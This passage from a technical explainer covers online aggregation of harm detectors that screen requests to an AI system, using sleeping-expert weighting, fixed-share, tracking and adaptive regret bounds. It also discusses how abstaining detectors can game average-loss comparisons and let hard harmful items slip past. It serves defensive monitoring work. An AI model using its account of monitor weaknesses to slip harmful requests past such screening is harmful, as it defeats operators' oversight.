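A faster method that works for every sequence would be a major discovery. Kanade and Steinke (2012), in *Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts*, showed that when an adversary chooses both the losses and which experts are awake, an efficient algorithm whose average ranking regret vanishes would also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas from random examples. A DNF formula is an "or" of "and"s, such as "names a pathogen and asks for quantities, or names a toxin and asks about delivery". Whether such formulas can be learned efficiently from random examples is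 a long-standing open problem. *Dying Experts* (2019) credits Kleinberg and colleagues with an earlier hardness result for a restricted class of algorithms. That result depends on the widely believed assumption that RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are different.

A small construction shows why competing with the best ranking is hard. Each feature of a message has its own detector, which wakes when the feature is present and always answers "harmful". One more detector is always awake and always answers "harmless". A ranking that places some of the feature detectors above the "harmless" detector flags a message exactly when at least one of their features is present. Competing with the best ranking therefore means competing with the best "or" rule on arbitrary data, which is the problem the hardness proof starts from.

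The four-detector system avoids the difficulty because no two of its narrow detectors are awake together. A ranking therefore only determines, for each of the three subjects, whether the narrow detector or the general one comes first. If each subject has its own copy of the general detector, the awake-round guarantee covers every such choice, and the ranking regret under log loss is at most 3 ln 7, or about 5.84. The difficulty arises when many detectors overlap freely, since 20 of them can be awake in more than a million different combinations.

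Awake-round regret is easy to control only because a program can list the experts. *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2015) considers problems in which each option is a combination of parts, such as a way of cutting a network in two. For several of these problems, even controlling awake-round regret is as hard as learning DNF formulas, although availability and losses are random.

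One way to avoid the hardness is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives efficient algorithms whose loss is at most a constant multiple of the best ranking's loss, plus the usual regret. If the factor were 2 and the best ranking let through 1% of harmful requests, an error rate near 2% would satisfy the guarantee.

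Zhang (2025), in *Rank-Induced PL Mirror Descent*, claims to give an efficient rule with small ranking regret on any sequence, which would settle the DNF question. However, the proof appears to apply an inequality for convex losses to a non-convex loss, so the claim is not a safe basis for further work. Zhang also reports a finding by Bergam and colleagues that identifying the best ranking is NP-complete even when all the losses are known.

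Randomness in either the losses or the availability makes the problem tractable. Kleinberg and colleagues gave efficient algorithms for random losses. In *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses*, Neu and Valko (2014) let an adversary choose the losses but draw the set of awake experts independently each round from a fixed, unknown distribution. They compare against the best fixed policy, which is a stronger comparator than a ranking because it can choose a different expert for each possible set of awake experts.

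The method follows the awake expert with the lowest estimated total loss, after adding random noise. For rounds when an expert was asleep, it uses that expert's last observed loss as the estimate. If a detector wakes on 0.2% of rounds, each observed loss stands in for about 500 rounds. With four detectors and 100,000 items, the expected regret is at most 2,763, or 0.028 per item.

The estimate is right on average only if whether a detector wakes is unrelated to how hard the item is. That assumption is reasonable for a detector that is missing because a server timed out or because the operator runs it on a random sample to save money, but it is wrong for one that wakes because an item is about biology.

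### Detectors that skip the hard items

A detector that abstains when it is unsure is scored only on the items it finds easy. The awake-round guarantee still holds whichever rounds the detector skips, but it doesn't cover what happens in those rounds.

Suppose 160 of the 200 biology items are easy and 40 are hard, and all the hard ones are harmful. An operator can choose between two versions of the biology detector, identical except that the cautious one abstains on the hard items. The table shows the probability each detector assigns to the true label.

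| Detector | Easy items | Hard items | Average log loss on items scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, full version | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Biology, cautious version | 0.9 | asleep | 0.11 |
| General | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

The cautious version has the better average, although it never gives a better score than the full version. If the operator installs it because of that average, only the general detector scores the 40 hard items. It gives each one 0.2, below the blocking threshold of 0.5, so all 40 get through, and the aggregator's log loss on them is 64.4. With the full version, the aggregator's loss on all 200 items would have been at most 38.7, and ten easy items would have given the full version enough weight over the general detector for the system to block the hard ones.

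The guarantee holds in both systems. With the cautious version installed, the aggregator stays within 1.39 of it on the 160 easy items. On the hard items only the general detector is awake, so the aggregator's regret against it is zero, and the operator has removed the only comparator that would have shown the failure.

Abstaining on hard items distorts the weights less than it distorts the averages. If both versions run together, the full version gains weight on hard items because it does better than the combined score, while the cautious version's weight stays the same. Abstaining protects a detector's weight only on items where it would have done worse than the combined score, and on those items abstaining also improves the result. A vendor whose customers compare average losses therefore has a reason to abstain on every hard item, even when its detector would gain weight by answering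 better than the others.

Neu and Valko's method would go wrong here because it assumes that a sleeping detector would have done as well as it did last time. Measured by distance, the full version's loss is 0.10 on easy items and 0.40 on hard ones, or 0.16 on average. A cautious detector that has a loss of 0.12 on easy items and abstains on hard ones would look better, so the method would tend to favor it on easy items, even though the full version is more accurate there.

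An operator comparing detectors can correct for this by counting each abstention as a score of 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69. This raises the cautious version's average loss to 0.22, above the full version's 0.19. The substitution belongs only in the comparison, because filling in anything but the combined score during the weight update would change the weighted average. A detector that abstains because it is unsure has usually already computed a score, so the operator can also log the withheld scores and check them against any labels that arrive.

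## How does fixed-share follow a change in the best detector?

The most accurate detector can suddenly become one of the worst, for instance when an operator updates the model whose activations it reads. Hedge and the sleeping-expert rule both respond slowly to such a change because a detector's weight reflects its whole record. Suppose for now that all four detectors score every item.

For 10,000 items, detector A gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and detector B gives it 0.546. B's log loss is 0.5 higher on each item. With η = 1, its weight shrinks relative to A's by a factor of e^0.5 each time, and ends up e^5,000 times smaller. Then the two detectors swap places. B now gains by the same factor on each item, so it needs another 10,000 items to draw level. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because the deficit grows in the same proportion as the speed of recovery. (A program that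 stores the weights directly, instead of their logarithms, would round B's weight to zero, and B would never recover.)

While B catches up, the aggregator follows A almost completely and loses nearly 5,000 more than B over that period. Hedge's guarantee still holds, because after 20,000 items the two detectors have the same total loss and the aggregator's is within 1.39 of it. But an aggregator that followed A for the first half and B for the second would have lost 5,000 less than either detector. *Tracking regret* compares the aggregator's loss with that of a sequence of detectors like this one, which may switch up to m times.

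### The share step

Fixed-share comes from *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998). It starts with equal weights and updates them in two steps after each label.

1. Loss step: update the weights as Hedge does, then divide them all by their total so that they sum to 1.
2. Share step: take a fraction α from each detector's weight and divide it equally among the other detectors.

If a detector has weight v after the loss step, the share step gives it

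new weight = (1 − α) × v + α × (1 − v)/(N − 1)

Even a detector with v = 0 therefore ends the round with a weight of α/(N − 1). With four detectors and α = 0.0001, this minimum weight is 0.000033, and the maximum is 0.9999.

The floor limits how far B's weight can fall below A's. At the moment of the swap, A's weight is at most 30,000 times B's. B then gains on A by a factor of e^0.5 per item, so their weights are equal after at most ln(30,000)/0.5, or about 21 items, compared with 10,000 under Hedge. In practice it takes about 18, because B receives a little of A's weight every round and therefore starts slightly above the floor. B's weight is 2% after ten items, 20% after 15 and 97% after 25. These counts include only labelled items, since the loss step needs a label.

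### What ten changes cost

The tracking bound follows from Hedge's bound. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) treats fixed-share as Hedge applied to whole sequences of detectors.

- Generate a sequence at random. Pick the first detector with equal chances. In each later round, stay with the same detector with probability 1 − α, or move to one of the others with probability α.
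- The probability of one particular sequence with m changes is (1/N) × (α/(N − 1))^m × (1 − α)^(T−1−m).
- Treat every sequence as an expert, with this probability as its starting weight. Under log loss with η = 1, the regret against any expert is at most minus the logarithm of its starting weight.

Taking the logarithm gives

tracking regret ≤ ln N + m ln(N − 1) + m ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α))

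There are far too many sequences to store a weight for each. But all sequences that use the same detector in the current round give the same score and have the same possible continuations, so a program can add their weights together and store one weight per detector. The share step carries out the random move.

Each term is the penalty for one part of a description of the sequence. The table shows these penalties for four detectors, 100,000 items and ten changes, with α set to m/(T − 1), or about 0.0001.

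| Part of the description | Term | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which detector comes first | ln N | 1.4 |
| Which detector takes over at each change | m ln(N − 1) | 11.0 |
| When the changes happen | m ln(1/α) | 92.1 |
| That nothing changes in the other rounds | (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α)) | 10.0 |
| Total | | 114.5 |

The bound of 114.5 is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and equals about 165 bits. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, describe the extra loss in Herbster and Warmuth's bounds as proportional to the number of bits needed to encode the sequence. Little of this extra loss is avoidable. Running Hedge with equal weights on all of the roughly 6.5 × 10⁴⁸ sequences with exactly ten changes would give a bound of 112.4 nats, and fixed-share comes within about 2 nats of that with four weights.

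Over 100,000 items, the extra loss averages 0.0011 per item. The bound is less useful for short episodes. If B is temporarily better than A by 0.5 per item, a comparator that switches to B and back makes two changes, which add about 20.6 to the bound. The episode has to last about 41 items before the benefit of switching exceeds that increase. A campaign of 15 harmful requests may be over before the weights have moved much.

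Most of the regret bound comes from the timing of the changes, which limits the value of an extension by Bousquet and Warmuth. The extension distributes the shared weight according to earlier sets of weights, so a detector that was once the best, such as a fraud detector in tax season, can regain weight more quickly. This shrinks the bound's term for identifying the best detector but counts the timing of each change twice. With four detectors, the identification term is only 11 nats, so shrinking it doesn't make up for the extra timing term. By these bounds, the extension helps only with tens of thousands of detectors or more.

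For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) prove in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* that the tracking regret is at most the description cost divided by η, plus Hedge's noise term, ηT/8. Their version also returns part of the shared weight to the detector it came from, so the floor is α/N and the description cost is slightly higher, at 117.4. The best η for ten changes is about 0.097, which limits the tracking regret to about 2,420, or 0.024 per item. Recovery is also slower than under log loss. With this learning rate and a gap of 0.5 in loss, a detector at the floor needs about 219 items to match the leading detector's weight.

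Herbster and Warmuth's second algorithm, Variable Share, can do better when some sequence of detectors has a very low total loss. The amount of weight that a detector shares depends on its recent loss, so an accurate detector gives away little. According to Koolen and de Rooij, the extra square loss from not knowing when to switch detectors depends on the total loss L of the best sequence instead of the number of rounds, through a term of order m ln(L/m). Variable Share has no useful guarantee under log loss because its regret can be infinite.

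### Choosing the share rate

The bound is lowest when α equals the actual frequency of changes, m/(T − 1), which nobody knows in advance. The table shows the effect of other rates when there are ten changes. The last column gives the number of items a detector at the floor needs to catch up, with a gap of 0.5 per item.

| Share rate α | Bound on tracking regret | Items to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 150.6 | 30 |
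| 0.00001 | 128.5 | 25 |
| 0.0001 | 114.5 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 181.5 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 1,063 | 11 |

An operator who is unsure what rate α to use should choose a low one. Dividing α by ten adds 2.3 nats of loss for each change, and there are only ten changes. Multiplying α by ten can add loss on every item, because more of the weight is always on detectors that are currently worse. The table assumes the worst case, in which those detectors give the true label a probability of zero. If they are nearly as good as the best one, a high rate adds much less loss.

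The penalty for a wrong rate can grow in proportion to the length of the run. Koolen and de Rooij give a result by Monteleoni and Jaakkola, which compares a fixed-share aggregator at rate α with one at the best rate in hindsight, α*. The difference in total log loss is at most

(T − 1) × [α* ln(α*/α) + (1 − α*) ln((1 − α*)/(1 − α))]

With α* = 0.0001 and α = 0.001, this is 67 after 100,000 items and 670 after a million.

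One remedy is to run five fixed-share aggregators, one for each rate in the table, and combine their scores with Hedge. The total log loss would be at most ln 5, or 1.6, above that of the best of the five, so the bound for ten changes would be 116.1. Monteleoni and Jaakkola use a finer grid of about √T rates, which would be 316 here. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* shows another method, which learns the rate from the data much as one estimates the bias of a coin. Learning the rate this way adds at most ln 2 + ½ ln T, or 6.5 nats, to the log loss, but the program has to store far more than one weight per detector. The five-rate version is simpler and, for ten changes, has a lower bound.

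It is even simpler to let the rate fall over time. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) shows that with α = 1/t in round t, the tracking regret is at most ln N + m ln(N − 1) + (m + 1) ln T. For ten changes the bound is 139, about 25 more than with the ideal fixed rate, but the operator doesn't have to guess m or T. The system also stays responsive as the rate falls. At the 100,000th item, a detector at the floor would need about 25 items to recover from the same gap of 0.5, only four more than with α = 0.0001. A falling rate is a sensible default for an operator who can't predict how often the best detector will change.

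None of these versions accounts for changes that come in clusters, such as several in the week after a new model is released. Koolen and de Rooij propose a model based on the number of rounds between changes, which can make another change more likely soon after the last one. However, its bound doesn't show any gain from clustering, and in its general form the computing time grows with the square of the number of rounds. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) keeps the form of the share update fixed but lets its settings adapt after each loss. One version uses a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots.

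### Regret over every interval

An operator looking into a bad week wants to compare the aggregator with the detector that was best that week. *Adaptive regret* makes this comparison over any interval of consecutive rounds, as the aggregator's loss minus that of the best single detector on the interval. A guarantee on adaptive regret has to hold for every interval at once, so it covers whichever week the operator picks.

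Fixed-share has such a guarantee because of the weight floor. Whatever happened before the interval, each detector enters it with a weight of at least α/(N − 1), and the share step never removes more than a fraction α of a detector's weight. Under log loss with η = 1, the regret on an interval of n rounds is therefore at most

ln(N − 1) + ln(1/α) + (n − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))

for any interval that begins after the first round. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that this is the exact worst case when the aggregator's loss is the mix loss, which for log loss is its actual loss. The worst case occurs when a detector gives the true label a probability of zero just before the interval and is then the only one to get anything right.

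With four detectors and α = 0.0001, the limit is about 10.3 for an interval of 20 items and 10.4 for one of 1,000. That is 0.52 per item in the short interval, which guarantees very little, and 0.01 per item in the long one. The limit holds against every detector on every interval, so adding the limits for the stretches between changes gives the tracking bound, which compares fixed-share with a changing sequence of detectors.

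Adamskiy and colleagues also show that for any rule that assigns weights to the detectors, there is a version of fixed-share whose worst-case adaptive regret is no higher on any interval. Its rate may have to vary over time. This result is for mix loss. The upper bounds carry over to other mixable losses such as square loss, but whether fixed-share is optimal for those was an open problem when they wrote.

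The same rule follows from the sleeping-expert method. Each detector gets one virtual copy for every round, which sleeps until that round and stays awake from then on. The awake-round regret against a copy that wakes in round 5,000 is the regret against the original detector from round 5,000 onwards. All the awake copies of a detector give the same score, so a program can add their weights and store one number per detector. In each round, a new copy of every detector wakes and adds weight to that detector, as the share step does. If all the copies start with equal weight, the result is exactly fixed-share with α = (N − 1)/(N × t) in round t.

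For bounded losses, the length of the interval matters more. *Dual Adaptivity* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between weakly adaptive regret, which is the largest regret over intervals of any length, and strongly adaptive regret, which sets a separate limit for each length. A weak bound of order √(T ln T) is about 1,070 for 100,000 items before constant factors, so it is no help on an interval of 1,000 items, where the regret can't exceed 1,000 anyway. The best general methods achieve a strong bound of order √(n ln T) for intervals of length n, or about 107 here. If the operator knows which length matters, fixed-share is enough. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a bound that limits its regret to at most 68 on any interval of up to 1,000 items when it is tuned for those intervals.

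### When the best detector changes too often

The average tracking regret falls towards zero only if changes become rarer relative to the number of items. If the best detector changes once every 100 items, the bound on this regret under log loss, with the ideal α, is about 0.067 per item, however long the run. If it changes once every ten items, the bound is 0.43.

A better algorithm couldn't remove this extra loss. Suppose that at the start of every block of ten items, one detector gives a score of 0 and another gives 1. Whatever score the aggregator gives, an adversary can choose a label that gives it a loss of at least ln 2. On the other nine items, every detector gives the right answer with certainty, so the aggregator can't make up the loss. A comparator that follows the right detector in each block has zero loss, so the aggregator's average regret is at least 0.069 per item, however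 many blocks there are.

The best detector can change very often in ordinary traffic, even without an adversary. Suppose the three narrow detectors scored every item, and each was the best on its own subject while the general detector was the best on everything else. The best detector could then change 20,400 times in 100,000 items, once before and once after each of the 10,200 items on a narrow subject. The tracking bound would be 0.73 per item, which is worse than the loss of 0.69 from giving every item a score of 0.5. If the narrow detectors sleep outside their subjects, the set of awake detectors shows which subject an item belongs to, and the aggregator only has to track changes in accuracy within each subject.

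## How can sleeping and sharing be joined in one rule?

Sleeping-expert weighting freezes a detector's weight while it abstains, and fixed-share moves a little weight between detectors after every label. A system whose detectors abstain and also change in accuracy needs both, but neither rule specifies what the share step should do with a sleeping detector's weight. That weight could go to the awake detectors, be shared in the same way as the other detectors' weight, or stay unchanged. The choice determines how much a detector's weight still reflects its past performance when it next wakes.

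### Giving a sleeper's weight to the awake detectors

Devaine and colleagues adapted fixed-share to forecasters that abstain. In their version, only awake detectors have weight. After each label, the awake weights shrink as they do under Hedge. The rule then redistributes the weight among the detectors that are awake for the next item.

- A detector that is about to fall asleep gives up all its weight, in equal parts, to the detectors awake on the next item.
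- A detector that stays awake gives up a fraction α in the same way and keeps the rest.
- A detector that is just waking up starts with its equal part of what the others gave up, and nothing else.

The rule stores nothing about a detector while it sleeps, so the detector's record is lost.

Suppose the biology detector has 90% of the weight on biology questions, and the next item is an ordinary one that only the general detector scores. The general detector then has all the weight. When another biology question arrives, the biology detector receives α/2 of the weight, which is 0.005% at α = 0.0001. If the biology detector scores the question 0.95 and the general detector scores it 0.30, the combined score is 0.30 and the question goes through. The system would need labels for eight such questions in a row before it blocked the ninth, but only one item in 500 in the running example is about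 biology.

The starting weight also depends on the previous item. If that item was about fraud and left the fraud detector with 80% of the weight, the biology detector starts with half of that, or 40%, even though the fraud detector's success is irrelevant to biology.

### Switches that abstentions force

This behaviour follows from the comparator that Devaine and colleagues chose. Like ordinary fixed-share, their rule is a fast way of running Hedge on whole sequences of detectors, but it allows only *legal* sequences, which name an awake detector in every round. When the biology detector sleeps, any sequence that was following it must switch to an awake detector, so the rule moves the biology detector's weight to the awake detectors.

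For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the regret against any legal sequence with at most m switches is at most

((m + 1) ln N)/η + (1/η) × [m ln(1/α) + (T − m − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηT/8

With the best η and α, this becomes

√( (T/2) × [(m + 1) ln N + (T − 1) H(m/(T − 1))] )

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the binary entropy. (The paper prints H without its minus signs, which would make it negative.)

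The formula resembles the tracking bound for detectors that never sleep, but m now includes every switch that an abstention forces. Suppose a detector is awake on a random 5% of items, and the comparator follows it whenever it is awake and the general detector otherwise. The comparator then switches between neighbouring rounds with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, which gives about 9,500 switches in 100,000 rounds even though neither detector's accuracy changes. With four detectors, the bound is about 47,200, or 0.47 per round. If the loss is the distance between score and label, an aggregator that gave every item a score of 0.5 would lose 0.5 per round, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

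Raising α to 0.095, to match the frequency of the forced switches, would not give the biology detector enough weight either. It would wake with 4.75%, and the combined score in the example above would be 0.33.

The rule suits the problem it was designed for better than it suits harm detection. A forecaster that specialises in winter sleeps through one long block each year, which forces only two switches. A biology detector can wake for a single question and then sleep again, so it can force switches much more often.

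Requiring an awake detector in every round can also make the comparator worse. In the Slovakian electricity data that Devaine and colleagues used, the best single forecaster had a typical error of 30.4 megawatts on the days it gave a forecast, while the best legal sequence with at most ten switches had an error of 32.1 megawatts. Some good forecasters had abstained on days when every available forecast was poor, but a legal sequence had to use one of those forecasts.

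### Charging a sleeper the aggregator's loss

Another way to join the rules is to keep a weight for every detector, asleep or awake. This method assigns each sleeper the combined score, as in the second reading of sleeping-expert weighting, and then runs ordinary fixed-share on all the detectors. Under log loss with η = 1, each round starts with the sleeping-expert update. The share step then takes a fraction α of every detector's weight, including the sleepers', and divides it equally among the other detectors.

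Mourtada and Maillard (2017) mention this combination in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* but give no bound for it. Pfitzner and colleagues define the corresponding regret but do not bound it for fixed-share. This regret compares the aggregator with a sequence of detectors, counting only the rounds on which the detector chosen for that round is awake. The bound below is therefore a short derivation from published results.

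- Once the gaps are filled, fixed-share receives a score from every detector in every round. Its tracking bound holds for any scores, so it holds for these.
- The comparator may name any detector in any round, but only the rounds on which the named detector is awake count towards the regret, because the rule charges a sleeper the aggregator's own loss.

The tracking bound of 114.5 nats for ten changes, four detectors and 100,000 items therefore still applies. If the named detectors are awake on 5,000 of those rounds, the extra loss averages at most 0.023 per awake round.

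The number m now counts only unforced switches between detectors. A comparator that stays with the 5% detector for the whole run makes no such switches, and the bound against it is ln 4 plus 10 nats, or 11.4. Under log loss, the 9,500 forced switches in the rule of Devaine and colleagues would raise the equivalent bound to about 44,600 nats.

These two figures cover different rounds. The smaller one leaves out the 95,000 items on which the detector sleeps, while a legal sequence names a detector for those items too. The seven-detector system covers every item by using separate copies of the general detector. A comparator can switch between the code detector and the general detector's code copy, and so cover all 5,000 code items. Fraud and biology work the same way. On the remaining items only one copy is awake, so the regret there is zero. Adding the bounds for the three subjects gives a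 regret of at most 146 nats against any plan that names a detector for every item and makes ten changes in total, however the changes are spread over the subjects.

When losses range from 0 to 1, the regret bound again depends on the learning rate η. If the four-step sleeping-expert update runs before the share step, the same argument bounds the regret by 114.5/η + ηn/8, where n is the number of rounds on which the named detectors are awake. If they are awake for 5,000 rounds and η is set for that number, the bound is 535, or 0.11 per awake round. If η is instead set for all 100,000 rounds, the bound over the same 5,000 awake rounds is about 1,256, or 0.25 per awake round.

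The loss charged to a sleeping expert strongly affects its weight when it wakes. *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation* (Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2025) also runs fixed-share over all the experts, but charges each sleeper the maximum loss of 1. With four detectors and the paper's learning rate for 100,000 rounds, a detector that sleeps for 500 rounds while the general detector averages a loss of 0.1 has its weight relative to the general detector cut by a factor of about 166. The paper's regret bound also requires the comparator to use an awake expert in every round, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of switches. The switches forced by sleeping experts would therefore make the bound too large to be informative.

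Their choice does no harm in their own problem, where a broker picks prices from a list that changes over time. When the broker's algorithm drops a pair of prices, it replaces the pair with two finer ones and does not bring it back, so the algorithm doesn't need the dropped pair's record. But a harm detector that abstains on one question may be the best one available for the next, so its record is still useful.

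### What a detector keeps while it sleeps

Charging sleepers the aggregator's loss protects their weights in the loss update, but the share step still takes a fraction from each of them and gives them a part of what the others lose. A sleeper's weight therefore drifts towards the average, 1/N. The distance from the average shrinks each round by a factor of

1 − αN/(N − 1)

With four detectors and α = 0.0001, this factor is 1 − 0.000133, so the distance falls to 37% of its initial value after 7,500 rounds of sleep.

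The drift affects bad records as well as good ones. A detector whose weight had fallen almost to zero would return to 1.6% after 500 rounds of sleep and to 16% after 7,500. This helps if the vendor has repaired the detector, but the data contain no evidence of a repair because the detector scored nothing while it slept.

The drift also appears in the regret bound, where the term for rounds without a change covers all 100,000 rounds, although the biology detector is awake on only 200. The bound on the detector's regret is 11.4 nats, or 0.057 per biology item, compared with 1.39 nats, or 0.007 per item, under sleeping-expert weighting without sharing.

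The obvious remedy is to share weight only among awake detectors. Each gives a fraction α of its weight to the others, and no weight moves if only one is awake. This differs from the rule of Devaine and colleagues because a detector that falls asleep keeps its weight.

Mourtada and Maillard do not analyse this rule, but a bound for it follows from their general result that the proof of the tracking bound still works if the switching probabilities differ from round to round. An operator can therefore set the probability of leaving a sleeping detector to zero. A round on which the named detector sleeps then adds nothing to the bound. Each change of named detector adds ln(1/α) plus the logarithm of the number of other detectors awake at the time.

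For ten changes between the code detector and the general detector's code copy, the best α is 10/5,000, or 0.002, and the bound is 74 nats. Sharing over all seven detectors in every round gives a bound of 122 nats. The first bound is lower mostly because there are fewer rounds in which a change could happen.

The bound is infinite for a sequence that moves directly between two detectors that are never awake together, such as those for fraud and biology, because no weight can pass between them. This hardly matters with copies of the general detector, because each narrow detector then competes only with the copy that wakes on the same items. The system splits into a small fixed-share aggregator for each subject, and the operator can give each one its own share rate. The problem is more serious when many detectors overlap irregularly, because the changes that the bound covers depend on which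 detectors happened to be awake together.

Another option keeps the share step for every detector but avoids the drift. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) describes a version of fixed-share, from earlier work by Herbster and Warmuth, that only enforces a minimum weight. After each label, it raises any weight below α/N to that level and scales the others down to compensate. Its tracking bound is 117.4 nats for ten changes, the same as for the version of fixed-share that returns part of the shared weight to its source. By the argument above, the bound also holds when sleepers receive the combined score. A sleeper above the minimum then loses weight only when another detector has fallen below the minimum. Robinson and Herbster prove that this correction always moves less total weight than the corresponding share step.

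The table compares the rules by the share of the vote they give a biology detector on the next biology question after it has been asleep. The detector had 90% of the weight on biology questions when it fell asleep, and only the general detector is awake in between. All the rules use α = 0.0001. In the rules that keep weights for sleeping detectors, the code and fraud detectors each start with a weight of 0.25.

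| Rounds asleep | Weight goes to the awake | Everyone shares | Only the awake share | Minimum weight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.005% | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| 7,500 | 0.005% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 30,000 | 0.005% | 51% | 90% | 90% |

Sharing with everyone does little damage when biology questions are the usual 500 rounds apart, but the damage matters for a detector that sleeps for a season. An operator who already has a copy of the general detector for each subject should let only the awake detectors share, since that rule has the smallest bound and preserves a sleeping detector's record. The minimum-weight rule is better for detectors that overlap irregularly, because its bound covers a change between any two of them.

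### Adding a detector

New detectors tend to be added mid-run, in response to a new threat. The operator has to give each one a weight, and the obvious choices fail. Without rescaling, Hedge's weights only shrink, so a detector that starts at weight 1 falls to e^(−1,000) after 10,000 items with a log loss of 0.1 each. A fifth detector that entered at weight 1 would then immediately dominate the vote.

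Mourtada and Maillard solve this by treating a new detector as one that has been asleep since the start. They assign it the aggregator's loss on every earlier item. Under log loss with equal starting weights, the fifth detector enters with a weight of 0.2, and the operator multiplies the four existing weights by 0.8.

The aggregator's regret against the new detector, counted from the item at which it arrives, is at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, whether that is item 100 or item 90,000. The limit for the older detectors rises from ln 4 to ln 5. The rule can be run without knowing in advance how many detectors will arrive or when, and its computing time grows only with the number already present.

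Other starting weights give a bound that does not depend on how many detectors arrive later. In one version, a detector that enters alone in round τ has a regret of at most ln τ + ln(1 + ln T). For a detector that enters halfway through 100,000 rounds, this is 13.3 nats, so equal weights give a better bound unless there are several hundred thousand detectors in total. A harm-detection system will have far fewer, so equal weights are the sensible choice.

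This version of the rule does not follow later changes among the detectors. To add sharing, Mourtada and Maillard needed a different device. Simply filling in scores for detectors that do not exist yet would mean storing and sharing weight with an unknown, perhaps infinite, number of them. Their *muting trick* sets a detector's weight to zero until it enters, and lets no sequence name it before then. With a share rate of 1/t in round t, equal starting weights and log loss, the tracking regret is at most

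(k + 1) ln M + (k₁ + 1) ln T

where M is the final number of detectors, k is the number of changes and k₁ is the number of those that go to a detector already in the system. A change to a detector at the moment it enters adds no ln T term, since the operator knows when that moment is.

Suppose the system grows from four detectors to ten, and the best detector changes ten times. The bound is 83 nats if six of those changes are to newcomers on arrival, and 152 nats if all ten are to established detectors. These figures assume that every detector scores every item once it joins. If detectors also abstain, an operator can fill in the combined score for their missing scores, as before, and the bound then covers the rounds on which the named detector is awake.

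Even with a low bound, the newcomer may have little influence at first. If its weight is 0.2 and the general detector's is 0.4, it contributes a third of the combined score on items that only those two score. If it gives a new kind of attack 0.95 and the general detector gives it 0.10, the combined score is 0.38 and the attack passes. Once that attack is labelled, the next one like it gets a combined score of about 0.80 and is caught. An operator who has already tested the new detector can give it a larger starting weight, which lowers the bound against it and slightly raises the bounds against the others.

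### When an old threat returns

Some harms come back, such as tax fraud every spring or an old jailbreak rediscovered on a new forum. If the relevant detector slept in the meantime, the rules that freeze its weight already deal with this. A detector that stayed awake is harder to handle, because it may have done badly for months, leaving its weight near the minimum when it becomes useful again.

Bousquet and Warmuth extended fixed-share for this case by favouring detectors that once led. They call the method mixing past posteriors, where a posterior is the set of weights just after a label arrives. The version with the better bound gives recent posteriors more importance than old ones, but it has to store every past posterior, so memory and computing time grow with the length of the run.

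According to Robinson and Herbster, the method had no interpretation as Hedge over a set of experts until 2012, when Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth found one in *Putting Bayes to Sleep*. Their interpretation uses imaginary experts, each of which follows one real detector and has a fixed pattern of being awake or asleep over the whole run. If the best sequence alternates between the code and general detectors, two of these experts reproduce it, one awake exactly when the other is asleep. There are N × 2^T of these experts, but a program can store just two numbers for each real detector: the total weight of the experts following it that are awake and the total weight of those that are asleep.

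Sleep here is a bookkeeping device, unrelated to whether a detector gave a score. The bound counts the timing of every change twice because one imaginary sleeper wakes and another falls asleep at that moment, and each pattern has to include the moment separately.

Robinson and Herbster arrived at the same algorithm from a simpler direction. Their rule keeps a second set of weights, v, which is a slowly moving average of the main ones. After each label,

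new weights = (1 − α) × current weights + α × v

new v = (1 − θ) × v + θ × current weights

where θ sets how fast the average moves. They prove that this matches the 2012 method with suitable settings, and that its regret is lower than the earlier analysis showed. The timing of a change counts twice only when the change is to a detector that has led before. The first change to each detector counts once, as in fixed-share.

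Even with the lower bound, memory does not help when there are only a few detectors. The table gives the log-loss bounds that Robinson and Herbster state for ten changes between the same two detectors in 100,000 rounds. The fixed-share row is for the version with a bound of 117.4.

| Rule | 4 detectors | 1,000,000 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-share | 117 | 254 |
| Bousquet and Warmuth | 222 | 247 |
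| Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth | 207 | 232 |
| Robinson and Herbster | 198 | 223 |

In this example, the newest bound is lower than fixed-share's only when there are more than about 30,000 detectors. Robinson and Herbster's illustration uses 500,000 experts, 40 changes and 4,000 rounds.

Memory can shorten recovery more when there are more detectors. With four detectors, fixed-share guarantees each one a weight of at least α/4, and memory can raise this to at most α, a factor of four. When the returning detector's loss is 0.5 per item lower than the leader's, that factor shortens recovery by about three items. With a thousand detectors, memory could shorten it by about 14.

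Memory also slows the response to a detector that has never led. Its part of v is multiplied by 1 − θ each round. With the best θ for this example, about 1% of it is left after 50,000 rounds. If that detector suddenly became the best, it would need about nine more items to catch up than under fixed-share. For a small set of harm detectors, memory therefore shortens the response to an old threat by up to three items and lengthens the response to a new one, which operators have usually had less time to prepare for, by about nine.

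## What labels do the rules need, and what if they are late, partial or wrong?

All the bounds so far assume that each item's correct label arrives before the next item, which rarely happens in harm screening. At 30 seconds an item, one person would need about 833 hours to review the 100,000 items in the running example, so human labels tend to arrive late and cover a small fraction of the traffic. Operators often spend their review time on flagged items, which leaves the allowed items without labels. An AI judge can label everything quickly, but it makes mistakes.

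### Late labels

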